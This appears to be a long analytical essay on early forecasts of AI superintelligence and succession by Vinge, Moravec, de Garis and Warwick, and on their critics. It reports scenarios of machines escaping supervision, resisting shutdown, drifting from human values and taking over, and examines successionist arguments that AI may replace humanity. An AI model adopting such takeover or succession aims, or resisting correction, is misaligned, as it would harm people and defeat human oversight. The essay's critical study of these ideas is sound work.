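In *Singularity*, a post to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied with that and turned to timing. Most people would grant that descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. These are good objections to a simple link between speed and progress, but they weaken Vinge's wider argument less, because machines did not do the inventing in either period.

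Even if Hanson was right that people can understand such minds in general terms, they might not know what a particular one wants. Hanson had written about the minds' motives separately in July. Vinge (2007) still used the stronger language in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, describing events after the Singularity as being "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

### The forecast in December 2026

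Vinge named a definite window, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had teased him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. The window fits the expert opinion he reported from an August 1992 workshop, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge repeated the forecast in his 2003 comments and told friends in 2010 that he still stood by it.

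Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and the rest of his forecast covers another four years. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, which implies that nobody had yet built it. Altman runs OpenAI and has an interest in people believing this. By contrast, the economist John Quiggin (2026) wrote in October, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is "20 years away", which would put it in about 2046. But much of his post reproduces a book review he wrote in 2005, before anyone had built the systems he is now judging.

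Whether Vinge turns out to be right may depend on which of his descriptions one uses. In 2010 he wrote of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard, the Singularity has not happened as of December 2026. Altman claimed only that existing systems were smarter than people "in many ways". High test scores would not settle the question, since Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He was looking for a runaway process in which superhuman minds quickly create better ones.

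The programmer and blogger geohot (2026) doubts that this can happen quickly. In July he wrote in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that there was "still no hard takeoff", which he attributed to physical delays such as late or faulty parts and the three months a factory needs to make a chip. He still expects machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, to succeed humanity eventually. If he is right about the delays, the transition would be closer to the slow one Vinge hoped for, though it might also come later than Vinge predicted.

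## Why was Hans Moravec content for robots to replace humans?

Moravec thought nobody could stop robots from taking over, and he didn't mind, because he regarded them as humanity's children, who would carry on what mattered about it. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, quotes Vinge as calling Moravec beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists. Vinge hastily added that this was praise.

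### From genes to machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec noted that people inherit culture as well as genes. They keep this growing stock of culture in their brains, libraries and computers, and so far it has needed people to maintain it. Moravec expected robots to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, after which culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Human DNA would then be "out of a job" and humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he insisted that this was not oblivion.

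Moravec also objected to biology because a person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, while much of what the person has learned dies with the body. Brad Leithauser summed up this attitude in the title of his 1989 *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*.

Moravec based his dates on computing power. He compared the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer vision programs that do similar work, and concluded that matching a retina takes about a billion calculations a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) equated that with a million personal computers. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, so a millionfold increase would take forty years, and one personal computer would match a brain in about 2034.

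Moravec had already pushed back his predictions. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had hoped for human equivalence by the mid-1980s, before he collected a hundred data points on the history of computing and did the calculation properly. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the website Robot Books.com pointed out that in 1988 he had predicted human-level robots within forty years, that he was still saying forty years, and asked whether this would be like fusion power. "Patience," he replied. "Fusion now seems only 10 years away!"

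### Four generations of robots

In *The Age of Robots* and again in 1994, Moravec divided the route to human-level robots into four decades. Computing power is measured in millions of instructions per second.

| Period | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles ordinary objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from success and failure |
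| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulates its surroundings, rehearses tasks and imitates others |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 in the 1993 text, 30,000,000 in the 1994 text | Human | Reasons, and turns instructions such as "earn a living" into detailed plans |

The later figure for human-level robots continues the roughly thirtyfold rise per decade, so the earlier one may be a slip.

Robots that learn on the job are not working everywhere in 2026, though by this timetable they should be, perhaps as the largest industry on Earth. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls his forecast of computing power remarkably accurate. But it describes robotics as still confined to the factory, while language models write, code and reason well.

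Moravec expected reasoning to come last, in machines that could already see and move. Yet he also explained why reasoning might be easier to automate: perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. That observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, has proved more accurate than his timetable. The order matters because, under his forecast, people would have decades of experience with simple, useful robots before they had to govern any that could reason.

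### Humanity in retirement

When robots do all the work, people have no wages. Moravec proposed taxing the automated companies and paying the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age in stages until it reached birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, a conversation from before 1994, he said he had "free-market reflexes" but saw no alternative to redistribution. He thought there was no point in paying people to work harder when even the best of them could not compete with the machines.

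Voters would protect these pensions by refusing robots the vote and by building laws into the companies' software. Moravec imagined an elaborate version of Asimov's Laws, perhaps including all of corporate law, that would leave a company with "no desire to cheat". Law-abiding companies would have to join forces against any rogue company, and antitrust rules would make overgrown companies split up. Moravec evidently relied on people, not on intelligence, to make robots good. People would design what the robots wanted, and he put those wants in a part of the machine separate from its reasoning.

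Vinge objected that competition would favour machines without rules. Moravec's policing rule partly addresses this, because all the other companies would act against one that dropped its rules. But the rule works only while the law-abiding companies are stronger and can recognise a rogue. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

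Even if the laws held, people might control very little. Moravec expected companies to compete for customers by building increasingly accurate models of human psychology, until superintelligences were steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters would still set the tax rate, but the companies would strongly influence what voters wanted.

### Machines outside human law

Moravec's plan for keeping Earth safe would also create a danger that ends that safety. High taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push companies to do their research in space, where energy and materials are cheap. If the parent company then failed, nobody would supervise its research station. He told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

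He called these machines "Exes", short for ex-companies, and used the same word for people who had turned themselves into robots. Such people would have to give up their legal status as humans, pensions, votes and right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space, where no laws would apply to them. The ex-companies would start with built-in laws, but these would matter less as the machines redesigned themselves.

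Moravec expected the Exes to treat each other fairly decently. They would live indefinitely and could remember billions of others, so a reputation for honesty would be valuable and cheats would find few partners. But he also wrote that an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that this might be the routine fate of humans who left Earth too late. A good reputation attracts partners only if its owner has something to offer, and unaltered humans would have very little to offer an Ex.

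The Exes nearest Earth would be surrounded by others and unable to expand outward, so they would compete by thinking and turn all their matter into computers. This region of "cyberspace" would grow until it reached Earth. Moravec told Platt that he didn't think humanity would last long after that, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless". After the interview, Blair printed an extract from a book that Moravec then planned for 1994. The extract describes the cyberspace "memorizing the old universe as it consumes it". Whole biospheres might live on inside it as simulations without noticing the change.

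In *Robot*, Moravec extended the forecast to the whole universe, predicting that everything would eventually become part of an expanding sphere of pure computation, according to 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a new interview with him.

### The argument for succession

Moravec's reasons for accepting this future come to four claims:

1. Machines will be able to do everything people can do, including designing better machines.
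2. Competition will then lead machines to replace people, and nobody can prevent it.
3. The machines will be humanity's descendants, because they will carry on its culture and many of its values.
4. What descendants carry on matters more than whether humans survive in their present form.

Someone who accepted only the first two claims might well despair. Moravec was content because he also believed the other two.

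Moravec told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress "is inflicted on people". When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress, Moravec said they would get used to it. He also presented the process as a series of free choices. People will decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that seems conscious and devoted to them. But someone can want each of these robots without wanting robots to replace humans, and someone who refuses them all still loses Earth along with everyone else.

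This fatalism doesn't fit well with his plans for humanity's retirement. If people can hold superintelligent companies to the law for decades, they might also require every research station in space to shut down when its parent company fails. Moravec suggested extending the policing rules into a planetary defence, but he didn't explain why that defence would eventually fail. Rivalry between countries might be a reason, since each would be tempted to let its own companies break the rules. That would make replacement likely, perhaps very likely, but people might still prevent it if they organised themselves well enough.

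He also argued that change was necessary for survival, because sooner or later an ice age, an incurable disease or a large meteor would be more than ordinary humans could deal with. This is a good reason to have descendants who can live away from Earth, but not for them to come back and absorb it.

### Are the robots our children?

Moravec denied that humanity would meet its "demise". He told Platt that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. The comparison has some force, because most people accept that they will die and find some comfort in leaving the world to others who will live differently. Perhaps people who feel this way about great-grandchildren they will never meet could learn to feel it about machines.

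Moravec compared robots to children replacing their parents, but children don't normally take over the planet while their parents are still living on it. Human generations overlap, and the young usually don't cause the deaths of the old. The comparison would fit better if people gradually chose to stop having children and left everything to the robots, but Moravec described a takeover.

The comparison also assumes that the robots inherit human values. As Platt explained it, machine minds will develop from their original programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA, and so should keep many human priorities. But children get their values partly from having human brains and bodies, which make them feel pain, want company and usually become fond of whoever looks after them. Parents don't have to teach most of this, whereas a robot's designers would have to put in everything they wanted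 it to inherit.

Values would also have to survive many redesigns. Suppose, for illustration, that each new version of a machine kept 99% of the previous version's values. After a hundred versions, about 37% of the original values would remain, and Exes, which would redesign themselves continually, might get through a hundred versions quickly. Moravec saw the difficulty and gave them "constitutions", basic principles that they would rarely alter. But he expected the constitutions to evolve too, with the more effective ones spreading. A principle that helps a machine survive among other machines need not be one that humans would recognise as good.

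In Moravec's scenario, many of humanity's heirs would not start with human values in the ordinary sense. He thought ex-humans would probably stay decent, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath. But the ex-companies would begin as research divisions, and he expected them to keep "much of corporate law".

### Was Moravec indifferent to human survival?

The best evidence that Moravec was content with this is a 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, which Goertzel quoted seven years later. When Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots, Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant, because people were going to be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that life had always included unhappy lives and horrible deaths, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". He answered "But I would" when Dery said that he wouldn't equate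 extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of the social ladder.

Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, which is plausible. In June of the same year, Moravec finished an 8,500-word paper that discusses at length the effects he had called irrelevant, including how to give everyone a pension. He told Blair that the trick was to handle humanity's retirement "gracefully", and suggested international regulation to protect poorer countries. This suggests that he cared what happened to people. Still, calling those effects irrelevant fits his long-term view, in which humanity's retirement is temporary and the machines eventually take everything.

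In the *Wired* interview, he also said the machines would be curious about their creators, as people are about the origins of life. He said they could easily reconstruct human civilisation down to the atom by tracing events backward. He thought the machines were much more likely to resurrect people than people's biological children were.

Whether this counts as survival depends on what a person is. As a schoolboy, Moravec had suggested replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with equivalent artificial parts, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. He thought a person could survive the replacement of every part of the body and brain. If so, a sufficiently exact re-creation might also be the person, and he could sincerely say that nobody need be lost. This won't reassure people who think a copy is somebody else.

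Curiosity is also a weak guarantee of kindness. Biologists interested in the origins of life study bacteria closely without doing much to help them. Moravec said the machines would re-create people "any number of times", but he gave no reason to think they would ask those people first, and machines that re-created people to study their history might re-create the wars and famines too.

Moravec cared whether minds and culture continued, and he wanted living people to be comfortable in the meantime, so it isn't quite fair to call him "indifferent to human survival." He was, however, indifferent to whether humans continued in their present form, and he was prepared to let machines decide what became of everyone else.

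### Weizenbaum and Penrose

According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but Platt didn't give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since he didn't want anyone killed and proposed to support the whole population for life. His reply to Dery might still worry a reader, because in it he treats some people as failures whom evolution will discard. Moravec generally replied to critics that the robots would continue humanity and that people would choose them in the market. That defends him better against a charge of cruelty than against a charge of making decisions for other people.

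The mathematician Roger Penrose made a more detailed case in his February 1990 review for The New York Review of Books. He complained that Moravec took it for granted that all thinking, including conscious thinking, is computation. One alternative Penrose described was that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. The other, which he believed, was that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can imitate, in which case computers would never genuinely understand anything and would stay subservient.

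If Penrose's own view is right, robots will never replace humans. That prediction looks less safe now that computers reason well, though he could still deny that they understand anything. The other alternative, that computers can outdo people at everything without being conscious, is more troubling for Moravec. They could then replace humanity and leave a planet ruled by "insentient robots", with no conscious being to enjoy the inheritance.

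Penrose applied the same worry to Moravec's imagined surgery, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. The patient can press a button to compare each simulated part with the original tissue, and feels no difference. Penrose suggested that the patient's awareness might fade during the operation, leaving less and less of a mind to notice that anything was missing. If so, the patient's feeling no difference would be weak evidence that the simulation had preserved their awareness.

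Moravec answered Penrose in the *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992) and in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a review of Penrose's next book. In interviews he gave a practical account of consciousness. He said that a robot working among people would need a model of their feelings, and that if it applied that model to itself, it would describe itself as afraid or loving. He thought this came very close to human consciousness. He asked Platt how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it seems conscious and claims to be.

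Perhaps nobody could prove that a robot isn't conscious, but that doesn't show that it is. Moravec thought that people could program a robot to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was, so its testimony is poor evidence. The uncertainty matters more for his proposal to replace humans with robots than for most, because if humanity wrongly believes that its successors are conscious, there may be no conscious beings left. Someone who makes that mistake about a household robot only wastes some sympathy.

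Penrose also called the plan to reconstruct the past a "total misconception". He wrote that no increase in computing power would make it possible, because nobody could know the present physical state accurately enough to run the equations backward. This removes much of the comfort in Moravec's forecast, because anyone the machines had not recorded in detail before the takeover would be gone for good. Penrose did not share Moravec's trust in evolution among computer programs either. He noted that biological evolution was still ruthless after thousands of millions of years.

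### The dispute over AI successors

Marvin Minsky was also content for robots to succeed humans. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky thought people owed their minds to all the creatures that had lived and died during evolution, and had a duty not to let that work go to waste. This argument makes succession almost an obligation, but people could fulfil the same duty just as well by keeping alive the species that evolution produced.

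The view that AI should or may replace humanity is now called "successionism". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) connects Moravec's writing to technology executives who believe that superintelligent machines are inevitable and that humans must step aside when they arrive. Wright quotes Moravec's hope in 1987 that people would "take pride" when the machines called themselves humanity's descendants.

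Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a similar case on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that humanity has no common authority that could hold AI back, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power and resources over time. He concluded that either AI or people enhanced by it will succeed present humanity. He said people could choose whether to regard such machines as offspring and be proud of them.

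Sutton's reasoning has the same gap as Moravec's. It may show that succession is likely, but pride also requires a reason to think the successors will be good. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella tries to supply that reason by setting a standard. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future. Moravec had applied the same phrase to the robots regardless of how they turned out. Under Faggella's definition, a machine can fail to qualify, so someone has to check before handing over any control.

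Opponents of successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to replace humans, question both the view and the reasons people hold it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that such ideas spread partly because they are comforting. People who build AI, or watch others build it, find the risk of extinction painful to think about, and believing that extinction is a noble next step relieves the pain. A comforting belief can still be true, but people who work on AI have good reason to be suspicious when they find this one attractive.

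One question for Moravec on Branwen's website is whether, if he had to choose, he would prefer humans surviving without AI or AI spreading across the galaxy without humans. Another, drafted by an AI model, is whether researchers who want AI to share human values are "defending value, defending primates, or confusing the two". These researchers need not be confusing the two, since someone can agree that a happy, conscious machine matters as much as a person and still doubt that the actual successors would be happy or conscious. Even if they were, the people now alive would have a claim not to be pushed aside without their consent, just as a family may not be evicted because a nicer one wants the house.

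Moravec, now 77 and ill, remains calm about robots replacing humans. In the interview that 虎嗅网 describes, he says that AI is broadly on the course he predicted, that no species lasts forever and that humans will have to give way. But he admits that there might be an Oedipal conflict, in which AI turns on the humans who created it, and that neural networks surprised him. He had expected people to program advanced AI function by function, but neural networks develop their abilities from data. According to the article, this makes it even less likely that people can control them.

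The admission damages not only his timetable but also his plan for a comfortable retirement and his belief that the robots would inherit human values, since both relied on people writing the robots' likes and dislikes directly into their software. In another way, the new systems fit *Mind Children* rather well, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and so take in human culture more directly than the robots Moravec had in mind. But a machine can learn about people's values from that writing without adopting them.

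## Why did Hugo de Garis forecast a war over building godlike machines?

De Garis thought nobody could know how a superintelligent machine would treat people. He expected people to disagree so violently about whether to risk building one that they would go to war with each other. He set out most of this reasoning in his papers of 1989 and 1990, and added the predicted death toll later.

### Machines that change themselves

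De Garis made the philosophical argument in the 1990 paper, where he assumed that an artilect could redesign itself. Genes fix the basic architecture of a human brain, but an artilect could carry out "Darwinian experiments" on parts of itself and keep the changes that worked. The process would speed up, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

Any machine is a finite physical object, so its control over itself has to stop somewhere. At the top of its design there will be structures that determine how the rest works, with no higher structure to evaluate them. De Garis called these "givens". In a person they might include a dislike of pain or a love of one's children. If a machine changes one of its givens, it has no higher standard for telling whether the change is an improvement. In biology the standard is survival, and de Garis thought it "just possible" that an artilect would have no alternative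 to using the same one.

Once a machine no longer needs humans, it can survive without being kind to them, so its "moral circuits" might change until it felt no sympathy for people. De Garis imagined a shortage of materials on Earth in which the artilects decide to reduce the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species, a decision people could not foresee.

The step about standards is the weakest in de Garis's argument. A machine deciding whether to change itself still has its old givens and can use them to judge the change. If it cares about people, it can foresee that a version of itself without that concern might harm them, which gives it a reason to keep the concern. De Garis's reasoning fits a machine that changes itself at random and then assesses the result with whatever judgement it has left.

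Another passage in the same paper suggests a better argument. An artilect might experiment by making a modified copy of itself, and the copy might not let its parent switch it off if the experiment failed. Since artilects would not age, each experiment could add another permanent consumer of scarce resources. De Garis saw three solutions: run fewer experiments and stagnate, replace old versions with new ones, or migrate into space. If versions replace one another, the values that spread will be those of the versions that are good at surviving, even if no machine ever chose survival as a standard. But this requires many competing machines, and a single dominant one could avoid it.

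De Garis rejected Asimov's laws for a similar reason. Builders could give the first artilects a code that favoured humans, but random changes would alter the code along with everything else. He accepted that people would also build intelligent machines that always obeyed, but he didn't count these as artilects. His claim about disobedience is therefore partly a matter of definition, and it doesn't explain why anyone would build the disobedient kind.

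De Garis (2001) later answered this from his own work in *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript. The human brain has about a quadrillion connections, and he believed engineers would have to evolve such a thing because they could never design it from a blueprint. For his doctorate he had connected each of 16 simulated neurons to itself and to all the others, making 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. He explained the method with a hundred random strings, each producing a network that moves a pair of stick legs. The program copies the strings whose legs walk furthest, makes small random changes, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. He usually didn't try to find out how his later networks worked, because the answer would be tedious to get and wouldn't help him design another.

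Someone who builds machines through random mutations can't point to the part that forbids harm, or be sure there is one. Developers now train neural networks with calculated adjustments instead, but they still don't design the individual connections. De Garis was right about that, though it doesn't follow that such systems will rewrite themselves at random.

He also thought that what humans consider moral is "merely the result of our biological evolution", and that moral attitudes are ultimately physical and chemical phenomena. On this view, a machine with a different history could easily have different attitudes. He pointed out that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle, though in 2001 he made an exception for vegans. A mosquito is more intricate than anything twentieth-century engineers could build, but people swat it anyway. An artilect could likewise recognize how remarkable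 humans are and still kill them.

As with Vinge's animal comparison, an artilect might lack the reasons people have for killing. De Garis found it more credible that advanced artilects would leave Earth to explore the universe, but his forecast of war depended only on the possibility that they would not.

### Cosmists and Terrans

In 1990 de Garis expected the decision whether to build artilects to arise within 20 to 50 years, probably before there was a world state that could enforce a ban. He thought military powers would argue that they could not stop in case the "other side" built smarter "soldier robots". Vinge made a similar argument about bans three years later, but de Garis also considered the danger reason enough to set up a skeleton world government within a generation. By 2001 he had named the United States and China as the rivals, and he predicted that public opposition would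 drive military research into greater secrecy without stopping it.

People who wanted artilects for their own sake would also oppose a ban. De Garis asked readers to imagine that a ban had succeeded and to consider whether it should last forever. He suggested that humanity might have a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing might be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. His Cosmists believe this, while his Terrans think the survival of humanity matters more.

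In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis explained the Cosmist view with a story. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into larger creatures, which means there will be no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. If this is a tragedy, stopping evolution at the human level might be one too, although the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria". The story is persuasive partly because everyone who hears it has benefited from what happened to the bacteria. But letting evolution continue did the bacteria no wrong, because as far as anyone knows they have no experiences or plans, whereas people have both and would lose them if artilects wiped them out.

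The most committed Cosmists would hold that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings. De Garis did not justify this ratio, but it matches his estimates of computing power, which were about 10<sup>16</sup> bit operations a second for the brain and 10<sup>40</sup> for a hand-held artilect. Yet hardly anyone believes that a person who thinks twice as fast is worth twice as much.

Terrans argue that because nobody can calculate the chance that artilects will turn on humanity, nobody can show that it is small. They conclude that the only sure way to avoid the danger is never to build artilects. De Garis expected Terrans to regard stopping the Cosmists as self-defence, and to accept killing a few million of them to protect billions of people.

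De Garis's 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War* describes a "first strike" window. The Terrans might defeat other humans but could not defeat artilects, so they would have to attack before artilects existed. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves, which would give the Terrans more reason to hurry.

This part of the forecast is plausible because two groups that only want to protect what they value can end up fighting when each expects the other to attack. But it also assumes that they can't reach an agreement both would trust. De Garis called the decision binary, since people either build artilects or don't. In practice, the two sides could negotiate a limit on machine intelligence, laboratory inspections, or tests a machine must pass before anyone makes a more powerful one.

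De Garis considered several ways to avoid the conflict and found none convincing. In 1990 he suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects and take the consequences, but noted that the artilects might come back. Readers often proposed that people become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains, but he thought this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. By his figures, a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would outperform the host brain by so much that Terrans would see only an "artilect in human disguise".

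De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, his term for godlike machines, despite the risk. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the results ranged from 40% to 60%, and he concluded that an evenly divided humanity would fight more bitterly. The votes are poor evidence of how many people would fight, because people who attend a talk on godlike machines aren't a typical sample and voting carries no risk for them.

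### From a bitter conflict to billions of deaths

The forecast became more definite over the years. In the 1989 paper, de Garis discussed "rival political and technological scenarios". In 1990 he envisaged a "bitter ideological conflict" on a "planetary and military scale", but gave no casualty figures.

In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, posted to the Extropians list in August, Finney (1997) described an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. By then, de Garis's scenario had the Cosmists escaping into space to build their artilects, with the Terrans pursuing them "with intent to destroy", so the Cosmists needed weapons of their own as quickly as possible. Finney noted that Moravec expected machines in space to leave Earth alone for some time, whereas de Garis expected more violence in the short term.

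By 2001 de Garis thought it "almost certain" that the dispute would cause a major war in the second half of the century. He expected billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath". In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) wrote that he saw no way out, "so relentless is the logic". The 2008 paper added the stages leading to war. Political parties would form around the question, assassins would kill the heads of brain-building companies, arsonists would attack robot factories, and Terrans would seize power in a worldwide coup.

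The argument about self-modification gives no reason for this growing certainty and no way to estimate casualties. De Garis based his casualty estimates on a graph of deaths in major wars, which includes three past wars.

| War | Deaths on de Garis's graph |
|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 1 million |
| First World War | 20 million |
| Second World War | 50–100 million |
| Artilect war, late 21st century | Billions |

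The arithmetic is correct. On these figures, war deaths rose by a factor of 50 to 100 between about 1810 and 1942. If they rose by the same factor over the next 132 years, a war in 2074 would kill between 2.5 and 10 billion people.

Three wars are too few to establish a trend, however, and the result depends on which wars are chosen. The graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and by most estimates killed at least 20 million people. With it included, the death toll doesn't rise between the 1860s and the First World War. The graph also leaves out the period since 1945, in which no war has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

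De Garis said that any major war in the late twenty-first century would typically kill billions, so the graph would predict the same death toll for a war over territory or water. At best, it shows how destructive weapons are becoming, which has no bearing on whether people will fight over artilects.

In an article of February 2001, de Garis also extrapolated to billions of deaths from the number of people who had died for political reasons in the twentieth century, which he put at about 200 million. In 2008 he put it at 300 million. Even two billion deaths would be ten times the earlier figure, and one century's total is not enough to show a trend. The total also includes purges and genocides, in which governments often used hunger or rifles to kill people already in their power, so more advanced weapons would not necessarily have increased the number much.

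The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco extrapolated in the opposite direction. He was confident that Cosmists would not start a war because the human race is "gradually becoming gentler and more compassionate" (quoted in Abbott, 2012, *Transhumanism's Dark Side*). But de Garis expected the Terrans to strike first, so the Cosmists' gentleness would not be enough to prevent a war.

The size of the predicted death toll also weakens his account of why the war would start. In his account, the Terrans would kill a few million people to save billions. They lose this justification if they expect the war itself to kill billions, unless they would accept almost any number of deaths to prevent human extinction. De Garis did think humanity would have a better chance of surviving a human war than an attack by artilects. But in the scenario he found most plausible, the Cosmists have a superior weapon on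 an asteroid, and the Terrans want to destroy them but don't dare. Nuclear powers have been in a similar position for decades, which is dangerous but has not made war almost certain.

### Building what he warned against

De Garis was trying to build artificial brains himself. In 1993 he began announcing that he would make one with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In a 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he reported neural circuits containing 10 million neurons and expected to reach the target on time. Finney remarked that year that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". In February 2001 de Garis's team was only starting on a brain with nearly 100 million neurons, and he expected to reach a billion about four years later.

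De Garis described himself in the manuscript as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He wanted people to remember him as the "father of the artificial brain", but the thought of being the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he wrote that he knew to some extent what genocide means emotionally. Yet in the February article he wrote that it would be a greater tragedy for artilects never to exist than for humanity to be wiped out, though he admitted that this sounded monstrous.

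Readers often asked de Garis why he didn't stop his work. He replied that human-level machines were probably decades away, that simpler ones would meanwhile free people from boring and dangerous work, and that specialists have a duty to warn the public because they see the danger first. When he asked himself whether he would continue if billions of deaths were certain, his "cold Cosmist side" chose to push ahead, but his human side found the idea "totally repulsive". He thought he would have to live with the dilemma.

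This defence doesn't fit well with his account of why artilects would be so hard to stop. He expected brain building to become the world's largest industry, with armies and perhaps billions of livelihoods depending on it. If so, the work would be easier to stop in 2001, when a few small laboratories were doing it, than at any later time. Someone who wanted to leave the choice to humanity would have had good reason to stop early, or at least not to help the industry grow.

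### Warwick's forecast and the critics

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, made an even darker forecast about the machines themselves. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), he argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans. He imagined a defence network that can launch missiles without human approval and decides to fire before the enemy does. Switching it off would leave its owners defenceless. He wrote that people should be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

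According to the publisher's description of Warwick's book *March of the Machines* (1997), robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, or by about 2007, and Warwick wanted an anti-proliferation treaty. In October 1999 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, quoted a chapter set in 2050 from a 1998 book by Warwick. In it, machines keep many humans as labourers, who are useful because they can follow simple orders.

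Warwick's article, which doesn't mention de Garis, offers a rival forecast in which people lose control by depending on machines for defence and communications. This route to disaster is simpler than de Garis's because it doesn't require a mass movement of Cosmists or anyone to regard the machines as gods. De Garis also relied on military rivalry, but he expected many people to notice the danger in time to fight over it.

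In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby (2000) criticised Moravec, de Garis and Warwick for confusing what is possible with what is inevitable. Whitby pointed out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, and that robots would need a motive to seek power. This is a good reply to Warwick, whose case rests on intelligence alone. It affects de Garis less, because his artilects might kill people out of indifference and the war he forecast requires only that people fear them. But the charge of confusing the possible with the inevitable fits de Garis's later writing well.

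Chris Malcolm, who maintained a web page of arguments against a robot takeover, was more dismissive. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) called takeover predictions in general "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took them seriously. Even if he was right, de Garis's war could still happen if enough people took the danger seriously, and Malcolm's surprise suggests that quite a few already did.

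In his sympathetic profile *Hugo de Garis*, Goertzel admired de Garis's courage but found his politics much less convincing than his science. He doubted that there would be another world war, and thought that any such war would be about "old fashioned concerns like religion and money and national pride". He still considered the dilemma real and expected it to become a huge part of public debate, mixed up with other conflicts. De Garis's own account of military rivalry supports this view. If the United States and China both build artilects out of fear of each other, the likeliest war is between the two countries, with Cosmists and Terrans on each side.

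Yudkowsky questioned de Garis's sincerity. In June 2000 another subscriber to the Extropians list shared news of a Discovery Channel documentary about a "Gigadeath Artilect War" and jokingly blamed Bill Joy, Sun Microsystems' chief scientist, who had recently warned about new technologies. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that de Garis had been doing this long before Joy. He thought both men gave the impression that "it's all just a game to them", and that they chose their predictions and remedies for dramatic impact. He saw no sign that either cared about preventing the disasters they foresaw.

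Yudkowsky's criticism is harsh, but de Garis gave him some grounds for it. In the manuscript, de Garis admitted to describing the two sides in stark terms "for dramatic effect", and he belonged to a company that hoped to make a Hollywood film on the subject. But he also wrote that the prospect kept him awake at night, and he asked readers to send him any plausible scenario that avoided a catastrophe. Yudkowsky calls the forecast unrealistic without explaining why, so his post is a better criticism of de Garis than of the argument.

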